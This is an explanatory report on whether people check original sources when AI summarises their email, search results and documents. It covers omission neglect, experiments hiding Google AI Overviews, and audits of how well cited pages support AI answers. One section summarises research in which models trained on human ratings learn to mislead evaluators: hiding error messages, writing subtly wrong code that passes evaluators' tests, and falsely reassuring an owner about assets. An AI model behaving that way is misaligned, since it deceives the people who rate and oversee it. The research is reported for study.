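# Checking raw evidence when AI summarises, searches and reviews for us

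## What checking raw evidence means when an AI stands in between

Many people now read their email, search results, documents and code through an AI system that condenses the material first. This saves time but puts a step between the reader and the original. Checking raw evidence means opening the original, such as the email or web page, and comparing it with the AI's version. It matters whether people can still do this, whether they bother, and what happens to human control over AI when they don't.

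In November 2026 Google began rolling out AI summaries at the top of long email threads to all adult users of Workspace, its office software for companies and schools (Google, 2026). The summaries are on by default, but a user or an administrator can turn them off. Sood (2026), in *Google brings Gemini email summaries and writing tools to more Gmail users*, gives the everyday example of someone who opens Gmail after a busy day and finds 20 replies in one conversation.

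Suppose that person is a manager and the thread concerns a product launch (the details here are invented). According to the summary, the supplier will deliver on the 14th, the team has agreed to launch on the 20th, and a colleague will draft the announcement. But in the thread, the supplier wrote the 17th, and one engineer accepted the 20th only if a safety test passes first, a condition the summary omits. More than half of the replies are a bad-tempered argument about money, which the summary reduces to "some discussion of costs", so the manager gets a false idea of what the team is worried about. On the screen, these errors look no different from the accurate parts of the summary.

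The 20 emails are the *raw evidence*, the original items a claim rests on, before any AI has condensed them. In other cases it might be a web page, a document, a piece of code or a log. Gmail's summariser is an *AI intermediary*, an AI system that selects, summarises or judges raw evidence on a person's behalf. *Provenance* is a record of where a claim came from, precise enough to lead a reader back to the passage. A link to the supplier's sentence meets that standard, but a link to the whole thread barely does, because the manager would still have to search for the date. *Oversight* is people's ability to notice and correct an AI system's mistakes. The manager has it here only if someone can discover the wrong date before the venue is booked.

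Reading an AI's summary more carefully will not reveal what it missed in its sources. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) give an example in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*. Someone asked what it typically costs to add a second storey to a house, and an AI system retrieved three passages and answered that they didn't contain enough information to determine the cost. The answer looks cautious and sensible, and a second AI model that checked it without the passages found nothing wrong in three separate runs. When the researchers also gave the second model the passages, it flagged the answer because one of them put the cost at $100 to $300 per square foot.

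Kumar and colleagues also compared three checking models whose prices differ 10- to 17-fold. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the best model without the source scored 0.587, and the worst model with the source scored 0.775. Human experts will catch some errors from background knowledge, but they face the same basic limit. If a thread with the 14th in it and a thread with the 17th in it can both produce the same summary, no reader can tell from the summary which thread it came from. The checking model kept 98% of its ability to find errors when given only the most relevant 11% of the source, so a checker doesn't need the whole original. This is a good argument for identifying the exact passages behind a summary.

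### Why an omission is harder to notice than a false statement

The manager can check the date by finding one sentence in the thread, but an omission "leaves no text to point at" (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*). To discover that a condition is missing, the manager must either read the whole thread, which is the work the summary was supposed to save, or already know what ought to be in it.

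Psychologists call the human side of this *omission neglect*. People who lack important facts tend to judge as if they had them all, or assume that the missing facts resemble the ones they have (Mantel, Montag-Smit and colleagues, 2022, *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions*). Experts do better because they already know which facts they need. Prompting people to look for gaps also helps. Most of this research is about shoppers judging products, so it applies to email and documents only by analogy.

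AI checkers are worse at catching omissions than at catching added or altered statements. Fox and colleagues took pairs of clinical notes, one clean and one with a single planted flaw, and measured how often an AI checker gave the flawed note the lower score. Guessing would give 0.5. Across eight designs, the results ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 when the flaw was an added or altered statement, and from 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports a similar gap for AI models reviewing answer lists. Without extra information, they caught 71 to 86% of the items that did not belong and 10 to 15% of the items that were missing. A stronger reviewer with more information still caught a larger share of the items that did not belong than of the missing ones, though the size of the gap changed.

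The evidence about people is less clear. In an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025), physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. Fox and colleagues cite this experiment against a simple reading of their own result. It involved only twenty physicians and four flawed drafts, and physicians are experts who know what a message should contain. Still, people may be about as bad at catching factual errors as they are at catching omissions, although checking for one takes a different amount of effort than checking for the other.

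Fox and colleagues tested a partial remedy in which an AI first lists the facts in the original and then looks for each one in the note. This lets the AI search for specific facts instead of asking whether anything is missing. The more sensitive of their two versions flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the clean ones, so it still missed most of the notes with omissions. The method also works only for a checker that has the original.

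### Four conditions for a working check

A check against raw evidence works when the person can reach the original without relying on the same AI, checking it takes little enough effort, and the person actually checks.

Raw evidence can be out of reach for mundane reasons. If the manager forwards the summary to a colleague who was never on the thread, the colleague can't check the summary against it.

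Checking raw evidence mostly takes time. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave evaluators three minutes to decide whether an AI had correctly answered a question about a passage. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), which would take perhaps 15 minutes to read. Although evaluators could read the passage, they misjudged more than 40% of the answers, compared with the roughly 50% they would have misjudged by guessing.

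The person then has to do the check. In the experiment with physicians, they sent 35 to 45% of the flawed drafts entirely unedited, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). Some of those physicians may have checked and seen nothing wrong, so the figure is an upper limit on how many skipped the check. With email, people can skip it completely. In *Blame My AI Agent*, Siegler (2026) expects "I'm sorry, my AI agent didn't flag this for me" to catch on as an excuse among people who let AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf, run their inboxes.

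The easiest failure to overlook is relying on the same AI for the check. If the manager grows suspicious and asks the assistant whether anyone objected to the launch date, the assistant may omit the engineer's condition again, leaving the manager more confident but no better informed. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a worse case, in which an AI manages a person's assets and falsely assures the owner that they are growing. A statement directly from the bank would settle the matter. A link supplied by the AI is only partly independent, because the AI did not write the text but did choose the passage.

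### How many errors get through

Some simple arithmetic shows how much a given amount of checking achieves. Let an AI answer contain N claims, let e be the share that are wrong, let c be the share the reader checks, and let d be the chance that a check exposes an error when there is one. On average N·e claims are wrong. If the reader picks claims without knowing which are bad, each wrong claim has a chance c·d of coming to light. The errors that remain number

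N·e·(1 − c·d).

If an answer makes 20 claims with e = 0.1, it starts with 2 errors. A reader who checks one claim (c = 0.05) and never misses an error on checking (d = 1) reduces that to 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 on average. These figures are illustrative; real error rates vary a great deal between products and tasks, and in web search few people open the sources at all. But whatever e is, checking one claim in twenty removes one error in twenty on average. Checking a few claims picked at random also gives the reader a rough estimate of e.

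Diligence alone does not fix this if d is low. *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, from the PcMED Project, reports that physicians in the Biro experiment missed two thirds of the flawed drafts on average. With d at one third, a reader who checks all 20 claims still leaves 1.33 errors, so checking at that standard cannot remove even half of them. People do much better on some other tasks. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in medicine and dentistry, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people reviewed notes produced by speech-recognition software.

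The formula doesn't count omissions, which are not among the N claims, so the true number of faults is higher. It also ignores how expensive each mistake would be. A manager who checks only the delivery date, because a mistake there would be the most expensive, gets more out of one check than the figure of 1.9 suggests.

### People can reward only what they see

The same limit affects how developers train AI. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare or rate an AI's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer trains the AI to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. If the raters see only part of what the AI did, the training can only reflect that part.

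Lang and colleagues worked this out mathematically. In their model, G(s) is the true value of everything that happens in a run s of the AI. The rater sees only part of s, forms a belief about the rest, and rates the run by its expected value under that belief, G_obs(s). Given enough ratings, standard training favours runs with a high G_obs, whatever their G. Their example is an assistant that fails to install software. In one run the error message appears on the screen, and in another the assistant sends it somewhere the user never looks. A rater who takes the absence of an error message as a good sign prefers the second run, so training rewards the assistant for hiding the error.

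Lang and colleagues prove that, when events fully determine what the rater sees, an AI optimised in this way that falls short of the best true value will inflate its apparent performance, put effort into making a good impression, or both. The proof assumes unlimited ratings and raters who follow a simple formula. But raters commonly see only part of what happened, as when chatbot users give a thumbs-up to an answer without having seen the web pages behind it. Developers who know what raters can and cannot see can sometimes correct for this, but in other cases the ratings do not contain enough information to do so.

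The experiment by Wen and colleagues shows the effect with real people. After the models were trained on signals that imitate human approval, evaluators approved their output 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but it was barely more correct. In one question-answering set-up, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The models were small and dated from 2023 and 2024, so the numbers are weak evidence about current systems, but how the models gained approval is more instructive. Evaluators of computer programs tended to write two or three simple tests. The researchers rewarded the model for passing two simple tests, and it learned to write partly wrong programs that passed the evaluators' tests.

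An AI evaluator has the same problem. When Kumar and colleagues had a system revise its work using feedback from a checker that could not see the instructions, the share of requirements the work met fell from 84% to 70%. When they told the system to revise without any feedback, the share was 87%.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee an honest AI, even if every rating during training is correct. An AI that reports what it believes would earn the same ratings as one that reports what the evaluator would believe, so the feedback would not favour the honest one. Their reports would differ later, for instance on code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to find. The theorem does not give the odds of ending up with the wrong AI, and it does not cover methods that examine a model's internal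 workings. After training, a person who approves an AI agent's work based on the agent's own report is in much the same position as the rater.

### The case for the summary

Without a summary, people often wouldn't read all the originals, though the comparisons so far assume they would. Siegler used to clear the inbox every day by postponing most of it, and probably spent more time managing email than answering it. A manager facing 20 replies might have read only the last three, so a summary of all 20 could be an improvement, even with the wrong date in it.

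Human intermediaries are not fully reliable either. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinicians' notes with transcripts of the consultations and found material discrepancies in every note, on average 7 to 11 per note depending on the collection. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports six omissions and one invention in 50 AI drafts. In the six cases with omissions, 21 of the 36 notes physicians had written by hand left out the same item as the AI draft, which suggests that the omitted items did not matter much.

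An AI can also direct people back to evidence they would have missed. *OmitEHR* (2026) describes a tool that searches for omissions in AI-written hospital summaries. Two clinicians reviewed the ten most likely omissions in each of 25 summaries, and in 24 of the summaries both clinicians confirmed at least one. The tool therefore helped reveal that nearly all the summaries were incomplete, even though both clinicians agreed on only 28% of its suggestions.

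The summary therefore shows the manager more if they would otherwise have skipped the thread, but leaves them without the engineer's condition if they would otherwise have read the emails. Someone who skips 17 emails also knows they are unread, whereas someone who has read a summary may well consider the thread dealt with. Research on omission neglect gives some reason to expect this.

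## Google's AI Overviews and the fall in clicks to sources

In web search, the raw evidence is the web page, which a user can open with one click. Browsers can record that click, so it is easier for researchers to measure how often people open sources in web search than in email or office documents.

Since May 2024 Google has shown all its US users an *AI Overview*, an AI-written answer, on many result pages, usually above the ordinary links. The overview cites and links to some of its sources, but people can read the answer without opening them. A search that ends without the user opening any of the results is called a *zero-click search*. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* cites an analysis by the research firm SparkToro, in which as many as 68% of US Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click to a website. That figure doesn't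 measure the effect of AI Overviews, because result pages have carried extracts from websites for over a decade and many of those searches would have ended without a click anyway.

### An experiment that hid the overviews

To measure that change, Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, removed the overviews from some people's searches and left the rest of the page alone. They recruited people in the US through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser, on a desktop computer. They installed a browser extension that checked their recent history, to exclude people who rarely browsed, and then recorded their searches and clicks for two weeks. Between 7 January and 10 February 2026, 1,065 people took part, fewer than the roughly 1,500 in Agarwal and Sen's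 registered plan, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026).

The extension randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. A control group of 396 people saw Google as usual. For another 374, the extension deleted each overview and moved the other results up. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode, a Google service in which people search by chatting with its AI model, Gemini.

Google produced an overview for about 42% of searches. On those searches, people who saw the overview made an average of 0.38 *organic clicks* (clicks on unpaid links to other websites) per search, while people whose extension hid it made 0.61. The overview reduced organic clicks by 0.23 per search, or 38%.

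| Type of search | Clicks per search, usual Google | Clicks per search, overviews hidden | Zero-click share, usual Google | Zero-click share, overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google produced an overview | 0.38 | 0.61 | 72% | 54% |
| Google produced none | 0.63 | 0.66 | 50% | 47% |
| All searches | 0.52 | 0.64 | 60% | 50% |

These averages come from the April 2026 draft. Agarwal and Sen revised the paper in June and put the fall in clicks at 39.8% instead of 38%. In their account of the revised results, they report a relative rise in zero-click searches of 34.5% instead of 33%. The conclusion did not change. The more important additions were new tests of the quality of the clicks, the type of search, and what happened when the groups swapped places.

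Overviews didn't make up for the lost clicks by encouraging people to search more. People in the control group made about 98 searches each in two weeks, and there was no detectable difference in the group with overviews hidden. On the affected searches, the control group averaged 16 clicks per person over the same period, and the group with overviews hidden averaged about 7.6 more, or roughly one extra visit to a source every two days.

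Nearly all of the fall in clicks came from overviews at the top of the page, where Google put more than 80% of them. There, clicks per search were 0.32 with the overview and 0.60 without it. When the overview sat lower down, the figures were 0.68 and 0.69. Google does not choose the position at random, so searches with lower overviews may differ in other ways. The first ordinary link lost the most clicks. People opened it in 12 of every 100 searches with an overview, compared with 23 without one.

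According to Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren’t Lower Quality*, overviews appeared on 53% of searches for information, 15% of searches for a particular website and 6% of searches for a purchase or similar task. The lost clicks were concentrated in searches for information, where people are most likely to form a mistaken belief that a source could correct.

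### What random assignment settles

Before this experiment, researchers mostly compared searches that had an overview with searches that didn't. But Google shows overviews for particular kinds of search, such as questions, and someone who asks how many grams are in an ounce may not click on anything, with or without AI. Comparing the months before and after Google introduced overviews avoids that problem, but people's habits, the news and Google's ranking of results also change over that time.

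Random assignment deals with both problems. On average the two groups contained similar people, who asked similar questions in the same weeks, and the extension changed only the overview. The groups clicked about equally often when Google produced no overview and the extension had nothing to hide, which supports this. After the first two weeks the researchers swapped people between conditions. Search Engine Journal reports that clicks fell among those who began to see overviews and rose among those who stopped seeing them.

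The experiment also suggests that the older comparisons were less misleading than they might have been. With overviews hidden, searches that would have triggered one averaged 0.61 clicks and other searches averaged 0.66. The kind of question therefore accounted for only a small part of the gap in this sample, although nobody could have known that without hiding the overviews. The result applies most directly to desktop users who volunteer for paid research, and the experiment did not cover phones.

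### Whether people notice

After the two weeks, Agarwal and Sen asked participants about searching on Google. Both groups rated their satisfaction, the quality of the information and the ease of finding it at about 4 out of 5, with no meaningful difference between the groups. More than 95% of each group said they had noticed no change or were unsure, and those who were unsure showed no sign of having worked out what the extension did.

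People who opened many more sources therefore felt no better informed than people who opened fewer. This suggests that satisfaction is a poor warning of mistakes. As with the manager's email summary, a mistake in an overview looks like the rest of the text, so a person who never opens the source has no reason to be dissatisfied. But the ratings would also be the same if the extra visits had added nothing of value. The survey recorded opinions but did not test whether what people had learned was true.

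Participants were already used to overviews when the experiment began, so the change it tested was their removal. The survey therefore shows only that people don't notice when overviews disappear and they start visiting more websites. It is reasonable to guess that they also wouldn't notice if overviews appeared and they started visiting fewer.

The same ratings are some evidence against the view that overviews make searching easier, since people without them found it just as easy. But overviews might save a few seconds per search without the saving showing up in a survey two weeks later.

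When overviews appeared, participants who had described themselves as comfortable with AI tools made about 0.14 fewer clicks per search than the others. When the extension hid the overviews, both groups clicked about equally often. The pattern for trust in AI-generated information was similar but weaker, and chance could explain the difference in how much the overviews affected people with more and less trust. Some people evidently use the overview in place of sources more than others do, but even the less comfortable participants clicked noticeably less when it was there.

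### AI Mode and the second experiment

People in the AI Mode group of Agarwal and Sen's experiment made 0.36 clicks per search, compared with 0.52 across all searches in the control group. The researchers treat this result as exploratory because many people left the AI Mode group. Some uninstalled the extension, and others installed a different one to get around it. Those who stayed probably disliked AI Mode less than those who left, yet they rated both their satisfaction and the quality of the information at about 3 out of 5.

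A second team, Wang, Gleason, Bart, Wilson and Metaxa, ran a similar field experiment with 1,100 people, published in August 2026 as *AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals Without Improving User Experience*. Lazuk (2026) summarises the findings in *Examining New Research*. One group searched Google without AI Overviews or AI Mode, and another could use only AI Mode. Removing the AI features raised the share of searches that led to an outside website by 8.8 percentage points, and the AI Mode group's share was 18.8 points lower.

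The 8.8-point and 39.8% effects measure different things. The 39.8% is a relative fall in clicks on searches that had an overview. Across all searches in Agarwal and Sen's April draft, hiding overviews raised the share with at least one click from 40% to 50%. This 10-point rise is close to the 8.8 points Wang and colleagues found, even though their version also removed AI Mode. Because two separate teams found similar effects, it is less likely that the result came from a fault in one extension or an unusual set of volunteers.

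The two experiments agree less well on AI Mode. In Agarwal and Sen's data, the share of searches with a click was 10 percentage points lower in AI Mode, roughly half the fall in the other experiment. They counted a whole conversation as one search, so five questions and one click count as a single search with a click. This makes AI Mode look better for websites and may explain part of the gap. Participants dropping out may explain some of the rest.

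In the second experiment, AI Mode lowered participants' trust, satisfaction and sense of control. They complained that sources were too few or too similar and that particular websites were hard to reach. Use of rival search engines rose by 11.2 percentage points. An ordinary results page with an overview still has the links further down. People may object when sources become hard to reach, but not mind, or not realise, that they have stopped opening sources that are easy to reach. The complaints are only indirect evidence for this, because AI Mode differs from ordinary search in many other ways.

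### Records of ordinary browsing

The experiments measure the causal effects of overviews better than observational studies can, but observational studies can cover a broader population and separate clicks on an overview's own sources from clicks on other links.

In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) used browsing records from 900 US adults whom the Pew Research Center, a polling and research organisation, monitored in March 2025. The sample was designed to represent the US public. Participants made 68,879 distinct searches, about 18% of which produced an AI Overview. They clicked on a source cited in the overview in only about 1% of visits to pages with one. They clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with an overview, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They ended their browsing session after 26%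 of visits to pages with an overview, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

These gaps remained after the researchers adjusted for the wording and length of the search and for differences between people, but the researchers make no claim about cause. Their method also has limits. They reloaded the result pages in April, a few weeks after the original searches, to see which ones had an overview, and overviews could have appeared or disappeared in between. They recorded only the next thing a person did, so someone who searched again and then opened a source counted as continuing to search. They looked at no more than three cited sources per overview, the most that a desktop page displayed without a further click.

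Chapekis and colleagues note that an overview on a phone may show no sources until the user taps to see more. Opening a source then takes two taps, one to see where the answer came from and another to open the page, which adds effort to a check that few people make anyway.

Agarwal and Sen report that links inside overviews received 8% of all clicks. Pew's 1% is a share of visits, so the two figures can't be compared directly. By either measure, most people who go on to a website get there through the ordinary results. They may read something else on the subject without ever opening the pages the AI drew its answer from.

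#### The effect on Wikipedia

Google introduced AI Overviews in the US before most other countries. In *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) used this delay to compare search-engine visits to English Wikipedia articles with those to the same articles in German and French. After May 2024, English visits fell by 5.45% relative to the German edition and by 4.82% relative to the French one. They estimate the loss at about 100 million visits a month.

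An April 2026 version of the paper put the fall at about 15%. It counted page views from all sources, not just search, and used Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese articles for comparison. The newer version also includes a comparison with Japanese alone, over a shorter period, which gives 16.5%. Wikipedia lost search visits in every version, but the size of the loss depends heavily on the comparison language. The experiments don't require this choice, because the control group shows directly what people do when overviews appear.

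A loss of about 5% is compatible with the 39.8% fall in the experiment. If overviews appear on 18% of searches and cut clicks on those searches by 39.8%, total clicks fall by roughly 7%, assuming all searches would otherwise produce about the same number of clicks. Many readers of English Wikipedia live outside the US and did not yet have overviews for part of the period, which would lower that figure further.

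#### Links from ChatGPT

Chatbots now compete directly with search engines. According to Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026) in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, OpenAI said in November 2026 that ChatGPT's search volume had reached a fifth of Google's. In US desktop browsing records from October 2024 to July 2025, they found that people followed a link to an outside website in 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions and after 31.1% of Google searches. Of the households that used ChatGPT, 74.4% never followed a link from it in those ten months.

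Part of this gap exists because people also use ChatGPT for tasks that don't need sources, such as drafting letters or doing calculations, and some of its answers involve no web search. The researchers could not see what people asked, but when they compared sessions in which people were browsing similar kinds of website just before and after, the gap hardly changed. A ChatGPT session can also contain many questions, but a Google search is only one. That should favour ChatGPT, so its low figure is more striking.

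People followed ChatGPT's links most often while browsing websites for software developers (13.6% of sessions) or academic research (12.9%). The rate was among the lowest when they were browsing reference sites. This may be because programmers and researchers often need the original page for its code or data, while someone looking up a fact can stop at ChatGPT's answer.

The same records contain some evidence that chatbots help people find things. Overall, visits from ChatGPT were spread over more and smaller websites than visits from Google, although individual households did not visit a wider range. When households began using ChatGPT regularly, they searched Google, Bing and Yahoo more for about four weeks before their searches declined. Some conversations may have prompted people to look further, or people may have started using ChatGPT because they had a new project that needed a lot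 of searching.

#### People who search for documents

Someone who searches for research papers usually wants the papers themselves, so a summary is less likely to replace them. In *AI Overviews in Academic Search*, Schott, Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 30 social scientists and social science students to find material in an academic search engine. Each did one ten-minute search with an AI summary of the top five results and one without. They opened an average of 3.83 results with the summary and 4.67 without it, but with so few people this difference could easily be due to chance. People with the summary opened fewer results than people without it on subjects they already knew, but slightly more on unfamiliar subjects.

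One participant liked having a summary as a starting point but said that it had not reduced the work. Another would not have trusted the summary without checking it, and so found it redundant. Such checking protects against errors but also removes most of the benefit. Half of the participants preferred the version with summaries, eight preferred the version without, and the rest had no preference. Several of those who liked the summaries said that they helped with picking search terms or deciding which papers to open, and when used this way, an AI summary leads people towards raw evidence.

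### Google's account of the missing clicks

Google does not accept that overviews harm websites. Its head of search, Liz Reid, has said that they reduce "bounce clicks", visits that people quickly abandon because the page is no use to them. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has claimed that links inside overviews are better at sending people to websites than links outside them. Google objected to Pew's method but did not explain what was wrong with it or publish its own figures, according to Pixel Envy's *The Unknown Effect of Google A.I. Overviews on Search Traffic*. Google also disputes how the Wikipedia researchers measured visits from search, as Southern (2026) reports in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*.

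If overviews mostly remove useless visits, as Reid claims, then hiding them should bring those visits back and make the average visit look worse. Agarwal and Sen could test this, and Search Engine Journal reports that in their June revision, the average visit did not look worse when overviews were hidden. In both groups, about 4 in 10 same-tab clicks led back to the results page, and around 18% of visits ended within ten seconds without any interaction. Time spent on the website did not differ detectably either.

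We can use the April averages to check how many of the extra visits could have been bounces. We assume that people without overviews made the same 0.38 clicks per search as the control group, plus 0.23 extra ones. If 40% of the usual visits and all the extra ones had ended in a return to the results page, the overall return rate would have been about 63%. The researchers saw about 40%, so the extra visits cannot all have been bounces. But if half of the extra visits had been bounces, the overall rate would have been only 44%, and an experiment of this size might not detect a difference that small. Overviews may remove slightly more poor visits than good ones, but they clearly remove many ordinary ones too.

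Bounces are a doubtful measure of how useful a visit is to someone checking a claim. If a person opens a page to confirm a date, finds it and returns to Google eight seconds later, the visit counts as a bounce even though the check succeeded.

Site owners have had little data to judge the effect for themselves. By 31 August 2026, according to Search Engine Journal, Google was showing all of them how often their links appeared in AI Overviews and AI Mode, but these counts do not include clicks. *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (Southern, 2026) describes a website that opted out of Google's AI features to see what it would lose. The site estimated that 21% of its clicks had come from those features. It also saw a possible rise in clicks on its ordinary listings.

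That estimate comes from a single website and covers AI Mode as well as overviews, so it need not match the 8% in the experiment. It also answers a different question. When a website opts out, Google can still show an overview based on other sources, and people can still stop reading there. Any count of clicks has a similar limit, because it covers the visits that took place and not the ones that would have taken place without the overview. For that, someone has to hide overviews from a random group of people, which Google could do on a far larger scale than two university teams. Competition authorities in several places are now examining its AI search, as Radsch (2026) notes in *No Cure Without Evidence?*

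### A click is not a check

Click records do not show whether people checked an overview's claims. Someone who opens a website after reading an overview may want to buy something or read more on the subject, and may never compare the page with what the AI wrote. The page may not even contain the claim. People can also check without clicking, by reading the short extracts under the links or drawing on what they already know.

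Pew's data give a rough upper limit on how often people check an overview by clicking straight through to a page. About 1% of visits to a search page with an overview led directly to a cited source, and another 8% led to some other result. Even if every one of those clicks was a careful check, about nine in ten visits included no check, unless the person opened a source later.

Many searches need no check. Researchers call it *good abandonment* when a search ends without a click because the results page has already given the person what they needed, such as the spelling of a word or the running time of a film. In click data, such a search looks the same as one in which somebody accepted a wrong answer about the dose of a medicine. How much the missing clicks matter depends on how many searches need a check and how often the overviews are wrong.

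Even with overviews hidden, 54% of the affected searches ended without a click, and in those searches people saw little more than titles and short extracts. An overview may have told them something from pages they would never have opened. A further 18% of the searches ended without a click only when the overview was shown. In these, people lost contact with sources, because they would otherwise have opened at least one website.

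## How often the cited sources support what AI answers say

Few people open the sources an AI answer cites, so most readers trust that those sources support it. Researchers can test this by comparing the answer with the cited pages and looking for *unsupported claims*, which are statements that the cited source contradicts or does not address. An unsupported claim may still be true, but a reader cannot confirm it by following the link.

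### How an audit of citations works

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) reports a large audit of the AI summaries in Google's search results. Over 40 days in March and April 2026, the team's software ran 55,393 trending searches on Google, each in a fresh browser with no history. It saved 7,583 overviews and all their links. Half of the overviews cited at least eight sources.

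An AI model then split each overview into single claims. A sentence with two facts became two claims, and the model replaced pronouns with names so that each claim made sense on its own. Meanwhile the software downloaded the cited pages and removed menus and footers to leave the main text.

The same AI model compared each claim with the text of every page the overview cited and gave the claim one of five labels. The model was told that matching numbers are not enough to show that a page supports a claim. For example, if a page lists prices for two products and the overview swaps them, both prices appear on the page but the claims are wrong.

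| Label | What the cited pages contain | Example of a claim from an overview | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | The claim itself | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* | 84.6% |
| Vague | Looser or less specific support | The 2026 Oscars will end around 10:30 p.m. (one page gave that time for 2025) | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | Statements that conflict with each other | Dan Levy's film *Good Grief* dates from 2024 (one page had 2023) | 1.4% |
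| Incorrect | A contradiction | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon (it loops around the Moon without entering orbit) | 2.7% |
| Not addressed | Nothing on the point | Tickets for the Coachella festival are available on AXS | 7.0% |

An AI did the labelling, so two annotators checked a sample of its work, the claims from 100 overviews. They found fault with only 24 of 1,379 claims. But the model had also missed 273 facts, about one in six, so the audit never tested them. In the paper's example, an overview listed four television channels that would show the American football draft, and the model extracted claims about only three.

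The annotators then labelled 100 claims themselves, 20 from each category, and agreed with the model on 98. The model's label was too favourable in both disagreements. The annotators agreed with all the "incorrect" and "not addressed" labels, but with only 20 checked in each category, the error rate for either could still be as high as about 14%. They used the same references as the model, so their agreement does not show that those references were complete.

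### How many claims the sources support

Xu and colleagues tested 98,020 claims in this way. The cited pages clearly or vaguely supported 89% of them, leaving about one in nine unsupported. On 4.1% of claims, a page contradicted the overview or the pages conflicted with one another, and the retrieved text did not address another 7.0%. These figures count vague support as support, which is generous in a case like the Oscars example. Without the vague claims, the unsupported share would be 15.4%.

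The average overview contained about 13 claims, of which 1.4 were unsupported. The unsupported claims were concentrated in some overviews. Every claim was supported in 42% of overviews, compared with the roughly 25% expected if unsupported claims were spread at random, and fewer than half of the claims were supported in 205 overviews. A reader who finds one unsupported claim therefore has good reason to check the rest of that answer.

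#### Pages the software could not read

"Not addressed" means only that the claim was missing from the text the software could retrieve. The software did not download anything from nine social and video platforms, including YouTube, Facebook and Reddit, because they often require a login or block automated visitors. YouTube was the most frequently cited site, and such platforms supplied 14% of the links. If an overview took a fact from a video and no other cited page mentioned it, the claim was labelled "not addressed". The same could happen to a claim supported only by text behind a paywall, though fewer than 1% of pages had one.

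Cited pages can also change before the software visits them, hours or days later. An overview about today's weather may give a correct temperature from Google's live data, but the cited forecast may show a different one by then. In the climate category, where weather searches were common, the audit found support for only 48% of claims.

Xu and colleagues estimated how much the missing platforms could affect the unsupported share. About 60% of the claims labelled incorrect or not addressed came from overviews that cited at least one of these platforms. If the unread posts and videos supported all of those claims, the unsupported share would fall from 11.0% to 5.3%. That figure is too low, because a video cannot remove a contradiction on another cited page. If they supported only the claims labelled not addressed, the share would be 6.7%. The rate for this sample is therefore probably between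 7% and 11%, without adjusting for pages that changed. Even when a video supports a claim, a reader may have to watch much of it to find out.

Trending searches are also an unusual sample. More than a third of the overviews were about sport, so the result reflects questions about match schedules and players more than questions about tax or medicine.

#### A much lower figure for health questions

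For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) submitted 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations that OpenAI compiled to test AI systems. Many were much longer than a normal search, with a median of 31 words. Google produced an AI overview for 96.4% of them.

A small AI model built to compare statements with documents found support for 47.1% of the 12,175 cited statements it could check. To see how reliable it was, two people judged 100 statements between them. The model recognised 76.1% of the statements they considered supported and 90.9% of those they considered unsupported, so it was too strict. If p is the true share with support, the model should report

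0.761·p + 0.091·(1 − p).

Setting this equal to 0.471 gives p = 0.567, or 56.7%. The plausible range is wide, from 45% to 69%, because the correction is based on only 100 statements. A further 20.8% of all statements in the overviews were factual claims with no citation.

The subject alone does not explain the gap between this result and 89%. Health was the best-supported category in the earlier audit, at 94.8%, although it contained only 74 overviews. The two teams also asked different kinds of question. In Agnoli and colleagues' uncorrected figures, support fell from 52.2% on the simplest questions to 46.3% on the most complex, a real but modest decline.

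Agnoli and colleagues also used a stricter rule about links, requiring each statement to be supported by a page cited for that particular statement. Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page cited anywhere in the overview, so a correct fact with the wrong link could pass their audit but fail the stricter one. The stricter rule is closer to what happens when a reader clicks the link beside a sentence. Agnoli and colleagues were more lenient in another respect, because they passed a whole paragraph or bullet point if at least half of its factual sentences had support.

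The checking models also differed. Agnoli and colleagues note that their model found 67% support in an earlier evaluation of AI Overviews that the New York Times reported. Nobody has run both methods on the same overviews, so we can't tell how much each difference affects the results. An error rate for AI Overviews is hard to interpret without knowing the questions and the matching rule.

### Which sources the overviews cite

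Xu and colleagues measured the quality of the cited sources separately, because an overview can accurately repeat an unreliable source. They used a credibility score from 0 to 1 that combines expert and crowd ratings of news sites, on which Reuters scores 1.0 and Facebook about 0.4. The sites cited in overviews averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the ordinary results on the first page.

Part of this lead exists because overviews cite less social media and other user-posted material, which made up 14% of their links, compared with 41% of the first-page results. When the researchers repeated the comparison on sites that other rating systems cover, the lead shrank to less than 0.01 with two of the three alternatives.

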